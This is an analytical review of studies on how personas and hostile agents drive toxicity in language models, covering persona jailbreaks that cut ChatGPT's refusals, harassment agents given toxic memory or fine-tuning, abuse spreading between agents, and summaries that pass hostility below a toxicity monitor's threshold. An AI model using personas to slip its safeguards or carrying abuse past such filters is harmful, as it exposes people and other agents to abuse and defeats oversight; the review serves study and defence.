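Researchers measured how personas affect toxicity well before they could locate the effect inside a model. *Toxicity in CHATGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) tested the version of GPT-3.5 that ran ChatGPT in March 2023. The researchers used the system prompt to give the model 90 personas, including 69 historical figures, 12 common names and nine plain descriptions such as "a good person". Each persona commented on countries, religions, professions and other subjects, usually in reply to a request for something negative. In a separate task, it completed sentences taken from the web. The two tasks produced about half a million outputs.

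ChatGPT often declined to comment, and it could refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Deshpande and colleagues therefore reported both how often the model answered requests that invited toxicity (the probability of responding) and how toxic those answers were (the toxicity score, from Perspective API).

| Persona | Probability of responding | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.11 |
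| "A good person" | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| "A normal person" | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| "A bad person" | 0.96 | 0.62 |

When the model played "a bad person", it almost stopped refusing, and its answers became far more toxic. Historical figures fell in between. Dictators averaged a toxicity score of 0.40 and businesspeople 0.15. The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept the most toxic of several answers to each request, but they did this for every persona, so it can't explain the differences between them. In the sentence-completion task, which didn't ask for negative comments, the score still rose from 0.09 without a persona to 0.42 for "a bad person".

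### Newer models

Personas still work on newer models, as the jailbreak tests on Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 showed. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used eight models to write hate speech for training detectors, and found that safety-trained models refused less often when the request included a persona. The persona requests also presented the task as fiction, so the comparison can't separate the persona's effect from that of the fictional framing. Resistance to jailbreaks varies between models, and GPT-5-nano wrote no hateful text even with two older jailbreak prompts.

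Personas can also make a model safer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), which gives examples from Qwen2.5-7B, reports that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals on one jailbreak benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with personas were at first more likely than ordinary models to answer unsafe requests, but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. This difference partly faded as the conversation went on.

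When recent models agree to play a villain, they tend to play one badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to portray 800 fictional characters, divided equally into four moral levels. A judge model deducted points whenever a portrayal contradicted the character's description. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains, so the largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists. Models did worst with traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative", and often replaced scheming with plain aggression. A safety-trained model may therefore be better at producing open aggression, which toxicity classifiers detect best, than subtle cruelty.

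### Harassers with memory, plans and fine-tuning

In the harassment benchmark by Padhi and colleagues, a model plays its character to another agent, rather than to a person or a list of questions as in the earlier examples. The harasser has the explicit goal of harassing its partner in every condition, including the baseline. The other conditions add either earlier toxic dialogue placed in the system prompt as "memory", instructions to plan before each message, or fine-tuning on harassment conversations. The planning instructions use one of two formats. In chain of thought, the agent reasons step by step before it answers, and in ReAct it also chooses an action and considers its likely effect.

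The first figure in each cell below is the attack success rate over the first five turns, and the second is the refusal rate.

| Condition | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Role and goal only | 39.4% / 24.7% | 63.8% / 10.6% |
| With toxic memory | 99.6% / 8.0% | 64.2% / 10.6% |
| With chain of thought | 81.4% / 26.1% | 57.3% / 12.6% |
| With ReAct planning | 98.5% / 16.9% | 61.1% / 11.3% |
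| After fine-tuning | 99.4% / 5.2% | 96.9% / 1.1% |

Fine-tuning made abuse almost certain in both models. It raised Gemini's rate by 60 percentage points over the plain baseline. The paper's summary shows a negligible effect on Gemini (99.33% against 98.46% without fine-tuning) because both figures come from agents with ReAct planning. Toxic memory raised Gemini's rate just as much without any training. The ready-made openings discussed earlier may explain part of this increase, since insults in the first turn rose from 8% to 48%. But they can't easily explain the fifth turn, where the judge found insults in 73% of Gemini's conversations with memory and 11% without.

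Adding memory changed Llama's insult rate by at most a third of a percentage point on each of the five turns, so little that it would be worth checking whether the model used the memory at all. Planning even reduced Llama's abuse slightly. One possible reason is that a small model handles long instructions poorly, but the experiment didn't test this.

The rates also alternate from turn to turn. For Gemini with memory, the judge found insults in 48% of first turns, 3% of second turns, 71% of third turns, 10% of fourth turns and 73% of fifth turns, probably because the harasser wrote the odd turns and the victim the even ones. If so, nearly all the insults came from the agent instructed to harass.

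### Exaggerated imitations of real people

An agent can also become toxic without instructions to be hostile. Nudo and colleagues built agents to imitate 1,186 people who had discussed the 2024 US election on X, using a small and a large model from each of Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each agent replied to the same tweets as the person it imitated. Its prompt contained only a score for the person's political leaning in one condition, and the person's username, biography and 30 past tweets in the other.

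When given only a user's political leaning, all six models produced few toxic replies. They produced more when given the user's past tweets, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 exceeded the real users' 5% share of toxic replies. An agent that imitated someone perfectly would write a reply more toxic than all 30 of that person's example tweets only about once in 31 times. Google's models did so much more often.

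Nudo and colleagues call this generative exaggeration, and it affected more than toxicity. Agents based on DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users, and some campaign hashtags 10 to 15 times as often. When the same agents imitated politically neutral people, 71% of their replies were neutral if the prompt gave only the person's leaning, but only 13% were if it included past tweets. The examples apparently led the model to pick out a person's most noticeable traits and repeat them. An agent imitating someone who was occasionally rude could therefore be rude often, without being asked to.

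### Disposition or instruction?

These results have two possible explanations. The model may have a tendency towards abuse that safety training hides and a persona brings out, or it may be following instructions within a fiction, much as a novelist writes a murderer's lines. Both explanations predict abuse when the persona is "a bad person", so studies of hostile personas can't show which is right.

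A neutral persona is a better test. If a persona mainly releases something hidden, "a normal person" should produce clearly more abuse than no persona. If the model is following a description, abuse should rise only when the description calls for it. In the 2023 study, the toxicity score for "a normal person" was 0.14, hardly above the 0.11 without a persona, which supports the second explanation. The difference between the angel and the demon also supports it, as does the low toxicity of agents with only a political leaning, even in an election argument.

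The neutral persona did, however, nearly triple the probability of responding, from 0.13 to 0.38, so ChatGPT complied more often with requests for negative comments, though its answers stayed mild. Playing an ordinary human seems to have weakened the assistant's habit of refusing, and the requests supplied the negativity. The models also exaggerated the personas they were asked to imitate, which doesn't fit well with the explanation that they were following instructions. The exaggeration looks more like stereotyping than hidden malice. A role can also imply abuse that no one describes. Agents playing prison guards, for example, have become abusive without any assigned personality.

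Evidence from fine-tuned models also counts against treating a role-played villain as the model's hidden character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave a questionnaire on moral values to GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 while they played eight toxic characters. The characters scored low on care and fairness. Versions of the models made misaligned by fine-tuning on insecure code still scored high on both, and higher than before on other values. None of the eight characters resembled the fine-tuned models. Role-play and fine-tuning clearly changed the answers in different ways, though questionnaire answers are weak evidence of behaviour.

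On balance, instruction-following explains most of the abuse in these experiments, though any role can loosen the assistant's habits and models overplay the roles they are given. The reason a model produces abuse is a poor guide to how dangerous the output is. Shanahan and colleagues themselves observe that once a dialogue agent can send emails, the difference between taking an action and role-playing it begins to look irrelevant. An insult also enters the other model's context, whatever the reason for writing it.

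The harassment benchmark could test the two readings more directly if it included agents with no harassment goal. The most useful comparison would give Gemini the same toxic memory and opening but a neutral role. If its insults still rose sharply, the memory would be enough to produce abuse. Otherwise, the harassment goal would account for most of the abuse.

### Toxic agents as test instruments

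Researchers also use abusive personas deliberately, for example by giving one agent in a pair a hostile script and observing the other. Under the instruction reading, this seems legitimate as long as nobody counts the hostile agent's own abuse as a finding. That agent's toxicity rate shows whether the set-up worked, not how often agents turn abusive in ordinary use.

The hostile agent may also refuse its role. In a transcript in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 27B declined to play a sadistic character and wrote about empathy, then played the part fully after the researchers steered its activations. If such refusals are common, many of the supposedly abusive dialogues contain no abuse, and the partner will look more resistant than it is. Dropping those dialogues can also bias the results, because the partner might have behaved differently on the topics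 where the hostile agent refused. It is safer to report results both for all dialogues and for only those in which abuse occurred.

Partners can be compared fairly only if they receive the same amount of abuse. Two hostile agents that run on different models would probably differ in how often they insult their partners, which could explain a difference in how the partners behave. Messages written in advance would give every partner the same abuse, but the hostile side couldn't respond to what the partner says. A live agent is more realistic but needs a control, in which the same model plays a neutral character on the same topics. Because models tend to play villains as merely aggressive, a partner that withstands such an agent has withstood crude insults, and might still give in to skilled manipulation.

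## Does an abusive speaker make the other model abusive?

When only one agent has instructions to be hostile, its insults could lead its partner to write insults too. The partner's role and safety training work against this. Two studies have measured which influence is stronger. One had a hostile agent talk to polite assistants, and the other compared conversations that differed only in one agent's instructions.

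### One hostile agent and six assistants

In *The Toxicity Echo Effect*, self-published by the independent consultancy Savalera, Takács simulated 850 dialogues of up to 12 rounds between two agents. In 450 dialogues, the agents discussed everyday subjects such as morning routines. In the other 400, the initiator had instructions to write toxic, aggressive or inflammatory messages. The initiator always ran on Mistral-7B, and the responder was a helpful assistant running on one of six open models released before 2025. Every message that scored above 0.5 on Detoxify counted as toxic.

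In the hostile dialogues, 3,975 of the initiators' 4,050 messages (98.1%) were toxic, compared with 68 of the responders' 4,050 (1.7%). Those 68 replies came from 31 dialogues. In the table below, the total for each model is the number of dialogues multiplied by the average number of toxic replies in them.

| Responder | Dialogues with a toxic reply | Toxic replies per such dialogue | Toxic replies in total | Average round of the first one |
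|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 (18%) | 1.33 | 12 | 3.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 (8%) | 1.50 | 6 | 4.25 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 9 (18%) | 3.00 | 27 | 5.89 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 (10%) | 2.20 | 11 | 5.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 (2%) | 7.00 | 7 | 6.00 |
| Zephyr 7B | 3 (6%) | 1.67 | 5 | 6.00 |

The toxic replies that Takács prints quote insults rather than attack the other speaker. In one, the responder promised to stay calm and went through the initiator's messages one by one. It quoted the line "Ugh, your opinion is worthless" and answered that the initiator might not value its opinions. In another, the responder quoted an insult and suggested a kinder way to express the same frustration. Takács calls this quoting the toxicity echo effect and considers it the main way toxicity spreads between models.

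### Checking the figures

The number of hostile dialogues is uncertain. If nine dialogues are 18% of a model's total, each model had 50 dialogues, or 300 across the six models, not 400. The documentation of Savalera's *agent-dialogues*, the software that ran the simulations, also uses batches of 50 as its example. But 300 dialogues of 12 rounds contain at most 3,600 replies, and the reported 4,050 would need at least 338 dialogues. This uncertainty hardly affects the main result. The dialogue rate is 7.8% with 400 dialogues and 10.3% with 300, and the message rate stays below 2% either way.

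The comparison between models is much weaker. According to the study's abstract, some models, like Qwen2.5, produce up to seven times more toxic responses per dialogue than others. But only one Qwen dialogue had any toxic replies. It had seven, which is about five times the lowest average in the table, not seven times. Across all its dialogues, Qwen wrote fewer toxic replies than Llama, Mixtral or Mistral-Nemo.

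With 50 dialogues per model, the 95% confidence interval for the dialogue rate runs from about 0.4% to 10% for Qwen and from about 10% to 31% for Llama and Mistral-Nemo. A chi-squared test across all six models gives a p-value of about 0.04. This is weak evidence that the models differ, and it isn't enough to rank them.

Takács also infers that extended exposure weakens a model's safety, because the first toxic reply came on average between rounds 3 and 6. A constant risk would produce much the same timing. If a toxic reply is equally likely in each of 12 rounds, its average position is round 6.5, and in a dialogue with several toxic replies the first would tend to come earlier. Across the 31 dialogues, the first toxic reply came at round 4.9 on average. Larger models did not take longer to produce one, contrary to what Takács suggests. Qwen and Zephyr, with about 7 billion parameters each,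 had slightly later averages than Mixtral, with 47 billion.

Mistral-7B provides the most informative comparison because it played both roles. As an initiator with hostile instructions, it wrote toxic messages 98.1% of the time. As a responder, it wrote about six toxic messages across 50 dialogues, or roughly 1% of its replies. Its weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) were the same in both roles, so the instruction explains most of the gap between the speakers. The ratio of 58 to 1 between initiators and responders is therefore weak evidence of how well safety training resists abuse. Instructions seem to matter in larger discussions too. *Scalable Evaluation of Online Facilitation Strategies via Synthetic Simulation of Discussions* (2025) reports that models trained to follow instructions need special prompting to produce toxicity in simulated debates.

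### How much of it was quotation?

The printed examples make quotation a likely explanation for the toxic replies, but the statistical evidence is poor. Takács counted the pairs of consecutive words that toxic replies shared with the initiator's toxic messages, and found them in 30 of the 31 dialogues (96.8%), with an average overlap of 51. But two people discussing the same subject will share many pairs, such as "you are" and "of the", without quoting each other. The study doesn't give the overlap for non-toxic replies, which might be just as high. The other dialogue had no shared pairs, which contradicts the claim that all toxic replies arose through repetition.

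In two dialogues, one with Qwen and one with Mistral-Nemo, more than half of the responder's messages were toxic. The responder might have quoted insults that often because it answered every message point by point, or it might have started to argue back. Word-pair counts can't distinguish between these cases.

Classifiers do mistake replies that merely echo abusive words for abuse. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested several classifiers on pairs of hateful statements and replies by human experts. The replies objected to the statements and often repeated their words. Using its toxicity score, Perspective API flagged 20% of these harmless replies as hateful, and GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged 9%. Using its separate insult score, Perspective API flagged only 4% of the replies, but it missed 61% of the hateful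 statements.

At an error rate of 20%, false alarms would account for the whole 1.7% in the echo study if the assistants quoted abuse in only about one reply in twelve. This is only an illustration, since Detoxify is a different classifier and personal insults are different from hate speech. Gligorić and colleagues also found that the errors came partly from failing to recognise quotations. GPT-4 was more than three times as likely to call a reply harmful when it misclassified a quotation as the speaker's own words as when it identified the quotation correctly.

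Quotation doesn't always explain a high score, though. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) examined people's replies to newcomers in hateful Reddit communities. Replies that objected to hate scored about 88% higher for toxicity than replies that neither objected to hate nor expressed it. The average hardly changed when the researchers removed quoted text and replaced common slurs with neutral terms, so most of the hostility was apparently in the objectors' own words. Nobody has published the same check for the assistants in the echo study.

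### Conversations that differ in one instruction

The echo study also lacks a good comparison for its hostile dialogues. Its 450 everyday dialogues covered other subjects, and Takács doesn't report how many of their messages were toxic. A difference between the two sets could come from the subject as well as the abuse. Data from real platforms have the same problem. In the Reddit study, the more toxic a reply was, the more often it drew toxic follow-ups, but a heated subject could have caused both. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* also relies on observed exchanges. It audits Chirper.ai, a platform where only models post.

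A paired counterfactual run avoids this problem by repeating the same conversation with one change. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* to build simulated Reddit threads. Each thread began with a real post from a political forum. A "focal" agent wrote the first reply, and other agents continued the discussion. The focal agent had instructions to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other. Both runs used the same opening post, order of replies, random seed and instructions for the other agents.

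For each opening post s, the researchers calculated

Δμ(s) = μ(hostile run) − μ(neutral run),

where μ is the average Detoxify score of all messages that the focal agent did not write. The focal agent's own messages don't count because its instructions guarantee that they will be toxic. Nothing else in the set-up changes, so any systematic difference in the other agents' messages must come from the focal agent's behaviour. Opening posts that already scored above 0.5 were excluded as well, although the pairing would have cancelled most of their effect.

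A single pair is weak evidence. Even with the same random seed, the two conversations soon contain different words and can then diverge by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore used 200 opening posts. The design also compares hostility with constructiveness rather than with an ordinary reply, so part of the difference could come from the constructive agent's good example. This part is probably small, because scores in the neutral runs were already close to zero and a good example could hardly have lowered them.

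The other agents' instructions described each of them as an "engaged user" and didn't mention hostility. The responders in the echo study, by contrast, were assistants. In the main experiments, the other agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

### How far the hostility spread

Wang and colleagues tested seven arrangements, with 200 pairs in each. A chain is four messages deep, and each message answers the previous one. Each message gets three replies in a tree and five in a high-branching thread. Cross-linked threads add connections between the branches of a tree. The focal agent wrote either one hostile message or several.

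| Arrangement | Hostile messages | Average increase in toxicity score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | one | 0.268 | 0.207–0.279 |
| Tree | one | 0.107 | 0.013–0.220 |
| Tree | several | 0.225 | 0.087–0.388 |
| Cross-linked | one | 0.034 | 0.007–0.043 |
| Cross-linked | several | 0.155 | 0.043–0.294 |
| High-branching | one | 0.025 | 0.006–0.106 |
| High-branching | several | 0.060 | 0.020–0.103 |

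Toxicity increased in all seven arrangements. In the neutral runs, the average score never exceeded 0.0011, so nearly all the toxicity in the hostile runs depended on the focal agent. Several hostile messages had a larger effect than one, and the effect was smaller in threads with many branches, where most messages have calmer neighbours. Some of the intervals are very wide, so the ranking of the arrangements is less certain than the existence of an effect.

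The average increase of 0.268 reflects a minority of messages that Detoxify rated almost certainly toxic and many that it rated harmless, so it doesn't mean that every agent became slightly rude. In the chain, the most toxic 5% of the other agents' messages scored at least 0.93.

Hostility had faded by the last message in the chain. When the agents could read the whole thread, their scores in the hostile runs averaged about 0.27 overall and 0.14 in the last message. When each agent could read only the message it was answering, the average was about 0.17 overall and 0.02 in the last message. One hostile message therefore strongly affected the replies soon after it, but the effect nearly disappeared within four messages unless the agents could still read the insult. Four messages are too few to tell whether a longer thread with a full history would calm down or settle into a quarrel.

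### What a summary carries forward

Agents that work for a long time often can't keep the whole conversation in their context, so the software gives them a running summary. Wang and colleagues suspected that a summary could leave out the insults but still convey the hostility, which they call memory laundering. For example, no toxicity classifier would flag the sentence "the discussion has become heated", but an agent that reads it might still become hostile.

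To test for it, they had GPT-4o-mini update a summary of at most 80 words after each message. They then compared the scores of the next messages in the hostile and neutral runs, counting only cases in which the summary scored below 0.5 and so looked safe. Every summary did, yet the next messages averaged 0.141 in the hostile runs and 0.001 in the neutral ones. They call this difference of 0.140 the sub-threshold propagation gap.

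This gap isn't good evidence that the summary carried the hostility, because each agent also received the original message it was answering. For the first agent after the insult, that message was the insult itself. Average toxicity rose by 0.166 with the original message alone, and by only slightly more, 0.168, when the summary was added. The summary does seem to have made the effect last longer, since the final message in the chain averaged 0.147 with it and 0.017 without it.

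The condition in which agents received only the summary is a better test of laundering. These agents could not see the insult, and the summaries were mild, with an average toxicity score of 0.014. Some agents still became hostile, and they were very unlikely to be quoting anyone. The size of the effect is unclear because the reported figures conflict. The average increase was 0.012 but the sub-threshold gap was 0.097, although the two should be similar when all the summaries count as safe. The most toxic 5% of messages scored at least 0.68, which alone implies an average of at least 0.034. The summaries probably did lead to new abuse, but it may have been rare.

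The summariser was told to capture the tone of the discussion as well as the key points, and a summary of the facts alone might carry less hostility forward. Wang and colleagues also report that at least 99% of summaries would still have counted as safe with a threshold as low as 0.03. That can't be right if the hostile runs averaged 0.085 and no summary reached 0.5. With 99% of summaries below 0.03 and the rest below 0.5, the hostile runs could average at most about 0.04, even if they produced every exception. Anyone monitoring an agent's memory might therefore catch more of these summaries with a stricter threshold than the study suggests.

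The hidden effect was also much weaker in a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The gap was 0.015 (standard error 0.008), too small to distinguish clearly from zero. The ordinary increase in toxicity was still 0.130, so Llama did respond to hostility it could read.

### Which interventions worked

Wang and colleagues tried to stop the spread at different points. The results for GPT-4o-mini, in a chain with summaries, were as follows.

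| Intervention | Average increase in toxicity score | Sub-threshold gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Rewrite toxic summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Keep toxic messages out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| Replace toxic messages with a placeholder before storing them | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before storing them | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

The last two interventions almost eliminated the spread. Wang and colleagues conclude that software should clean a conversation before summarising it, since a finished summary may already hide the hostility. But keeping toxic messages out of the summary also happens before summarising, and it left most of the gap. The two successful methods also changed the message that the next agent read, so they may have worked because the next agent never saw the insult, whatever happened to the summary. The table supports this simpler explanation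 at least as well as theirs.

The result for rewriting summaries is hard to interpret. Under the study's formula, the software rewrites a summary only if the summary scores above 0.5, and none scored that high in the runs without any intervention. There should have been nothing to rewrite, yet the average increase fell from 0.168 to 0.024. The software may have rewritten more than the formula allows, or the two sets of runs may have differed in some other way.

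With Llama, the researchers could also train the model itself. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred of two replies. The preferred reply came from the neutral run and the other from the hostile run, but the model saw both in the hostile context so that it would learn to stay civil when others were not. This training cut the average increase from 0.130 to 0.061. Rewriting toxic messages before storage cut it to 0.031, rewriting summaries as well cut it to 0.011, and combining both with the training cut it to 0.006.

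For a developer, the most reliable step is to keep abusive messages out of the shared history. Training the model helped less by itself, though it would still offer some protection against messages the classifier misses. All of these methods use Detoxify both to find toxic messages and to measure the improvement, so the remaining toxicity could be higher than the scores indicate. A filter with Detoxify's weaknesses could also delete a reply that quotes an insult in order to object to it.

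### Effects without insults

An abusive speaker can affect its partner even if the partner stays polite. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) had pairs of agents debate controversial subjects until one convinced the other, and varied how toxic one of the agents was. They measured how long each debate lasted and which agent won, but did not measure the partner's language.

Debates with a toxic agent took longer. With GPT-OSS-120B, the average rose from 7.7 arguments without toxicity to 13.4 at the heaviest level. With Mistral Small 24B, it rose from 8.3 to 20.1, and debate length varied much more, with the standard deviation rising from 3 arguments to 16. With Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from 9.5 to 11.8 at the moderate level, and the model refused to produce enough debates at the heaviest level. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that larger models may be more robust, but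 the three models also come from different developers, so differences other than size could explain the result.

The toxic agent also won more often than its opponent. Abuse may wear a partner down, an effect that a toxicity score would not detect. But a hostile persona may also make an agent less willing to concede, which alone would lengthen the debates and give that agent more wins, without any change in its partner. Running the same debates with a stubborn but polite agent would show which explanation is right.

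### Repetition or new abuse?

The evidence so far suggests that whether an abusive speaker makes the other model abusive depends heavily on the other model's role. Assistants in the echo study rarely produced toxic replies, and the toxic replies that Takács prints were attempts to help that included the other speaker's words. The role of an "engaged user" in a political thread doesn't involve helping anyone, and the paired runs leave little doubt that a hostile participant made models in that role more toxic. In the harassment benchmark by Padhi and colleagues, nearly all the insults seem to have come from the agent instructed to harass, although its victim was not an ordinary assistant either.

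This conclusion is provisional because the two main studies differ in much more than the partner's role. They used different models and subjects, and one reports a share of messages while the other reports an average score. A direct test would give one model the assistant role in half of the conversations and the user role in the other half, and pair each conversation with a matching one in which the other speaker is neutral. If the role is decisive, the same insults should affect the model much more when it plays the user than when it plays the assistant.

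Masking quotations would show how much of each increase is repetition. This would be easy for the echo study, which has only 68 toxic replies and software that logs every message. If nearly all of those replies fell below the threshold with quotations masked, the assistants would have produced almost no abuse of their own. The most likely exceptions are the two dialogues with mostly toxic replies. If both ran to full length, they contain at least 14 of the 68 replies, so they could leave a noticeable message rate even if the dialogue rate fell below 1%.

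In the paired runs, masking would matter most where agents could read the original insult. Wang and colleagues didn't remove quotations, so some of the 0.268 increase in the chain may come from users who quoted the insult to object to it. The neutral runs should get the same masking, because removing words can change a score for reasons unrelated to abuse. Any clear difference that remained would be new abuse. Masking should change very little in the summary-only condition, because the agents had no insult to quote.

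Repeating an insult can still be harmful, because it puts another copy of the abusive words into the context, where a third agent may not treat them as a quotation. One could test this in a group by giving the next agent either the original reply or a version with the quotation masked, and comparing what it writes in each case.

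## Does it matter who speaks first and who has the higher rank?

The agent that opens a conversation writes its first message from its instructions alone, while its partner has a message to answer. In the echo study, the hostile agent was always the initiator, so speaking first might explain a little of the gap between initiators and responders. Rank could matter too, since the text that models learn from includes many guards who shout at prisoners and employees who obey their bosses. Two studies gave their agents unequal ranks. One measured abuse between a prison guard and a prisoner, and the other measured how often agents carried out unsafe requests from a superior or a subordinate.

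### A guard and a prisoner

Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2025), in *I Want to Break Free!*, based their experiment on the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which the psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned volunteers to act as guards or prisoners. In the first version of the paper, from 2024, they replaced the volunteers with pairs of agents running on five open models: Llama 3 8B, Command R 35B, Orca 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Each model produced 400 conversations of 19 messages, for a total of 2,000. The guard always wrote the first and last messages, so it wrote ten messages and the prisoner wrote nine.

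Both agents were told that they were in a prison, and each also had private instructions. The guard had to keep control and prevent rebellion. The prisoner's goal was to get either an extra hour in the yard or the guard's help with an escape. Some agents also had a personality. An abusive guard was told to be merciless and to humiliate the prisoner "if needed", and a respectful one was told to be humane and law-abiding. A prisoner could be rebellious or peaceful. In the "blank" condition, neither agent had personality instructions.

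Human annotators then removed the conversations that had broken down, for example because an agent switched roles. Mistral's and Mixtral's conversations broke down so often that the researchers dropped both models. Of the 1,200 conversations from the other three models, 993 remained. Orca 2 lost 37% of its conversations and Command R only 1.5%, so the results for Orca 2 describe its more orderly conversations.

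Campedelli and colleagues counted a message as toxic if it scored above 0.5 on ToxiGen-RoBERTa. That classifier isn't designed to detect personal insults, but OpenAI's moderation tool gave much the same pattern for harassment and violence. The guard was more toxic than the prisoner in every scenario except the one with a respectful guard and a rebellious prisoner, where both stayed mild.

### What the regression can and can't separate

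A linear regression estimated how each instruction changed the share of toxic messages in a conversation. Compared with a blank personality, an abusive guard raised the share by 25.3 percentage points and a respectful guard lowered it by 12.4. A rebellious prisoner raised it by 10.2 points and a peaceful prisoner by 2.6. The prisoner's goal changed the share by less than 2 points.

However, the design doesn't allow such separate estimates. Each model ran 40 scenarios, which combined five pairings of personalities with two goals, a warning about abuse that was present or absent, and a notice about the researchers that was present or absent. In one pairing, both agents were blank. In the other four, an abusive or respectful guard met a rebellious or peaceful prisoner. The guard had a personality only when the prisoner did too, so the data can't show how much of the change from the blank condition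 came from each of them. Adding 10 points to the estimated effects of both guard personalities and subtracting 10 from those of both prisoner personalities would fit the results equally well.

The published numbers are consistent with this. The two guard effects add up to 12.9 points and the two prisoner effects to 12.8, and some statistical software produces exactly this kind of equality when it has to divide up an amount that the data leave undetermined. The totals for each combination don't have this problem:

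| Guard | Prisoner | Predicted change in toxic messages, compared with two blank agents |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Rebellious | +35.5 points |
| Abusive | Peaceful | +27.9 points |
| Respectful | Rebellious | −2.2 points |
| Respectful | Peaceful | −9.8 points |

Replacing a respectful guard with an abusive one adds 37.7 points, while replacing a peaceful prisoner with a rebellious one adds 7.6. This difference doesn't establish that the higher-ranking agent has more influence over the tone of the conversation, because the two hostile instructions weren't equally hostile. The abusive guard had permission to humiliate its partner, while the rebellious prisoner was told to be strategic and smart, and to rebel only if the guard seemed to ignore its feelings and needs. A prisoner with the guard's instructions might have been just as abusive.

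Campedelli and colleagues' results show that a peaceful prisoner failed to calm an abusive guard. The researchers also suggest that submissive prisoners may provoke abuse, because guards were 7 points more toxic with a peaceful prisoner than with a blank one. But blank prisoners were paired only with blank guards, so this comparison can't support the suggestion.

### Abuse from guards without a personality

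Toxic messages also appeared when neither agent had a personality. The predicted share of toxic messages was 9.8 percentage points lower for the politest pair than for agents without personalities. Since a share can't fall below zero, this implies that roughly a tenth or more of the messages between agents without personalities were toxic. The amount varied widely between conversations.

FBK's *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), an article on the study from the Italian research institute where several of the study's authors work, concludes that assigning a hierarchical role was enough to trigger abuse. The experiment doesn't establish this, because even a guard with no assigned personality had orders to prevent insubordination and was in a prison. The prison setting alone may prompt abuse whatever the speakers' ranks, much as describing a character as a thug prompts threats. Isolating the effect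 of rank would require pairs of equals in the same prison, such as two inmates, and unequal pairs in places with a milder reputation, but the experiment included neither.

The published version of the paper adds GPT-4.1, which brings the total to 2,400 conversations. The analysis includes 1,600 of them, from four models. According to FBK, GPT-4.1 mostly kept to its role. The effects of an abusive and a respectful guard are again 25 and 12 points, but the persuasion results changed more. In the first version, the odds of success were 9.3 times as high for a prisoner who wanted yard time as for one who wanted to escape. FBK puts the difference at 35 times in the new version. The article has no separate toxicity figure for GPT-4.1. Since only a quarter of the analysed conversations came from this model, the average could look the same even if GPT-4.1 was much milder or harsher than the older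 models.

### Did the two agents react to each other?

Campedelli and colleagues report that they found no action-reaction pattern, meaning that one agent's abuse did not help to predict the other's. They used a test named after the economist Clive Granger, which asks whether a speaker's next score is easier to predict if one knows the partner's previous score as well as the speaker's own. For the prisoner, the equation is

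Pₜ = a + b·Pₜ₋₁ + c·Gₜ₋₁ + error,

where Pₜ and Gₜ are the toxicity scores of the prisoner and the guard in round t. If c differs clearly from zero, the guard's earlier behaviour helps to predict the prisoner's. The researchers ran the test separately on each conversation, in both directions. In no group of conversations were more than 25% of the tests significant.

That is weak evidence against a reaction, mainly because the conversations are so short. Each speaker sends only nine or ten messages, so each test has to estimate three numbers from at most eight or nine data points. The link between the two speakers (measured as a partial correlation, from −1 to 1) would have to exceed about 0.7 to count as significant. If every conversation had a fairly strong link of 0.5, only about one test in five would detect it. If the agents ignored each other, 5% of the tests should be significant by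 chance. The 25% figure is higher than that, but luck may have inflated it, since it is the highest among many groups, some of them small.

Speaking order causes another difficulty. The guard speaks first in each round, so the prisoner's message in round t answers the guard's message in the same round. If t counts rounds, as the equation implies, the test leaves out that guard message and uses the one from round t − 1. It would therefore miss an insult that drew an immediate insult, unless the effect lasted for another round. The test works better for measuring the prisoner's influence on the guard, because the guard's message in round t answers the prisoner's message in round t − 1.

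The study's regression suggests that the prisoner was reacting to the guard. The guard's personality affected the toxicity of the prisoner's messages as well as the guard's, and because the prisoner could not see the guard's private instructions, the effect can only have reached it through what the guard wrote. Some of the effect may come from prisoners quoting the guard, and some from the rebellious prisoners, whose instructions made their behaviour depend on the guard's. Still, the result agrees with the paired Reddit threads described earlier, where one hostile participant made the others more toxic.

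A better analysis would pool the 993 conversations, which contain nearly 8,000 replies by prisoners to a guard after the first round. It would allow each conversation its own average toxicity and test whether prisoners were more abusive than usual just after an unusually abusive message from the guard. The guard's toxicity with Llama 3 and Command R was generally highest in the first few rounds and then fell or stayed level, which suggests what a similar test might show for the guard. A guard's opening message can't be a reaction to anything, so this early abuse must come from the instructions and the setting.

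### Unsafe requests from superiors and subordinates

Rank may affect obedience more than it affects manners. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested this with 14 pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, and bishop and priest. Each agent also had a short persona from a large public collection, with about ten persona pairs for each role pair. To check that readers would notice the difference in rank, the researchers showed 50 pairs to three people, who on average judged 96.5% of them to be unequal.

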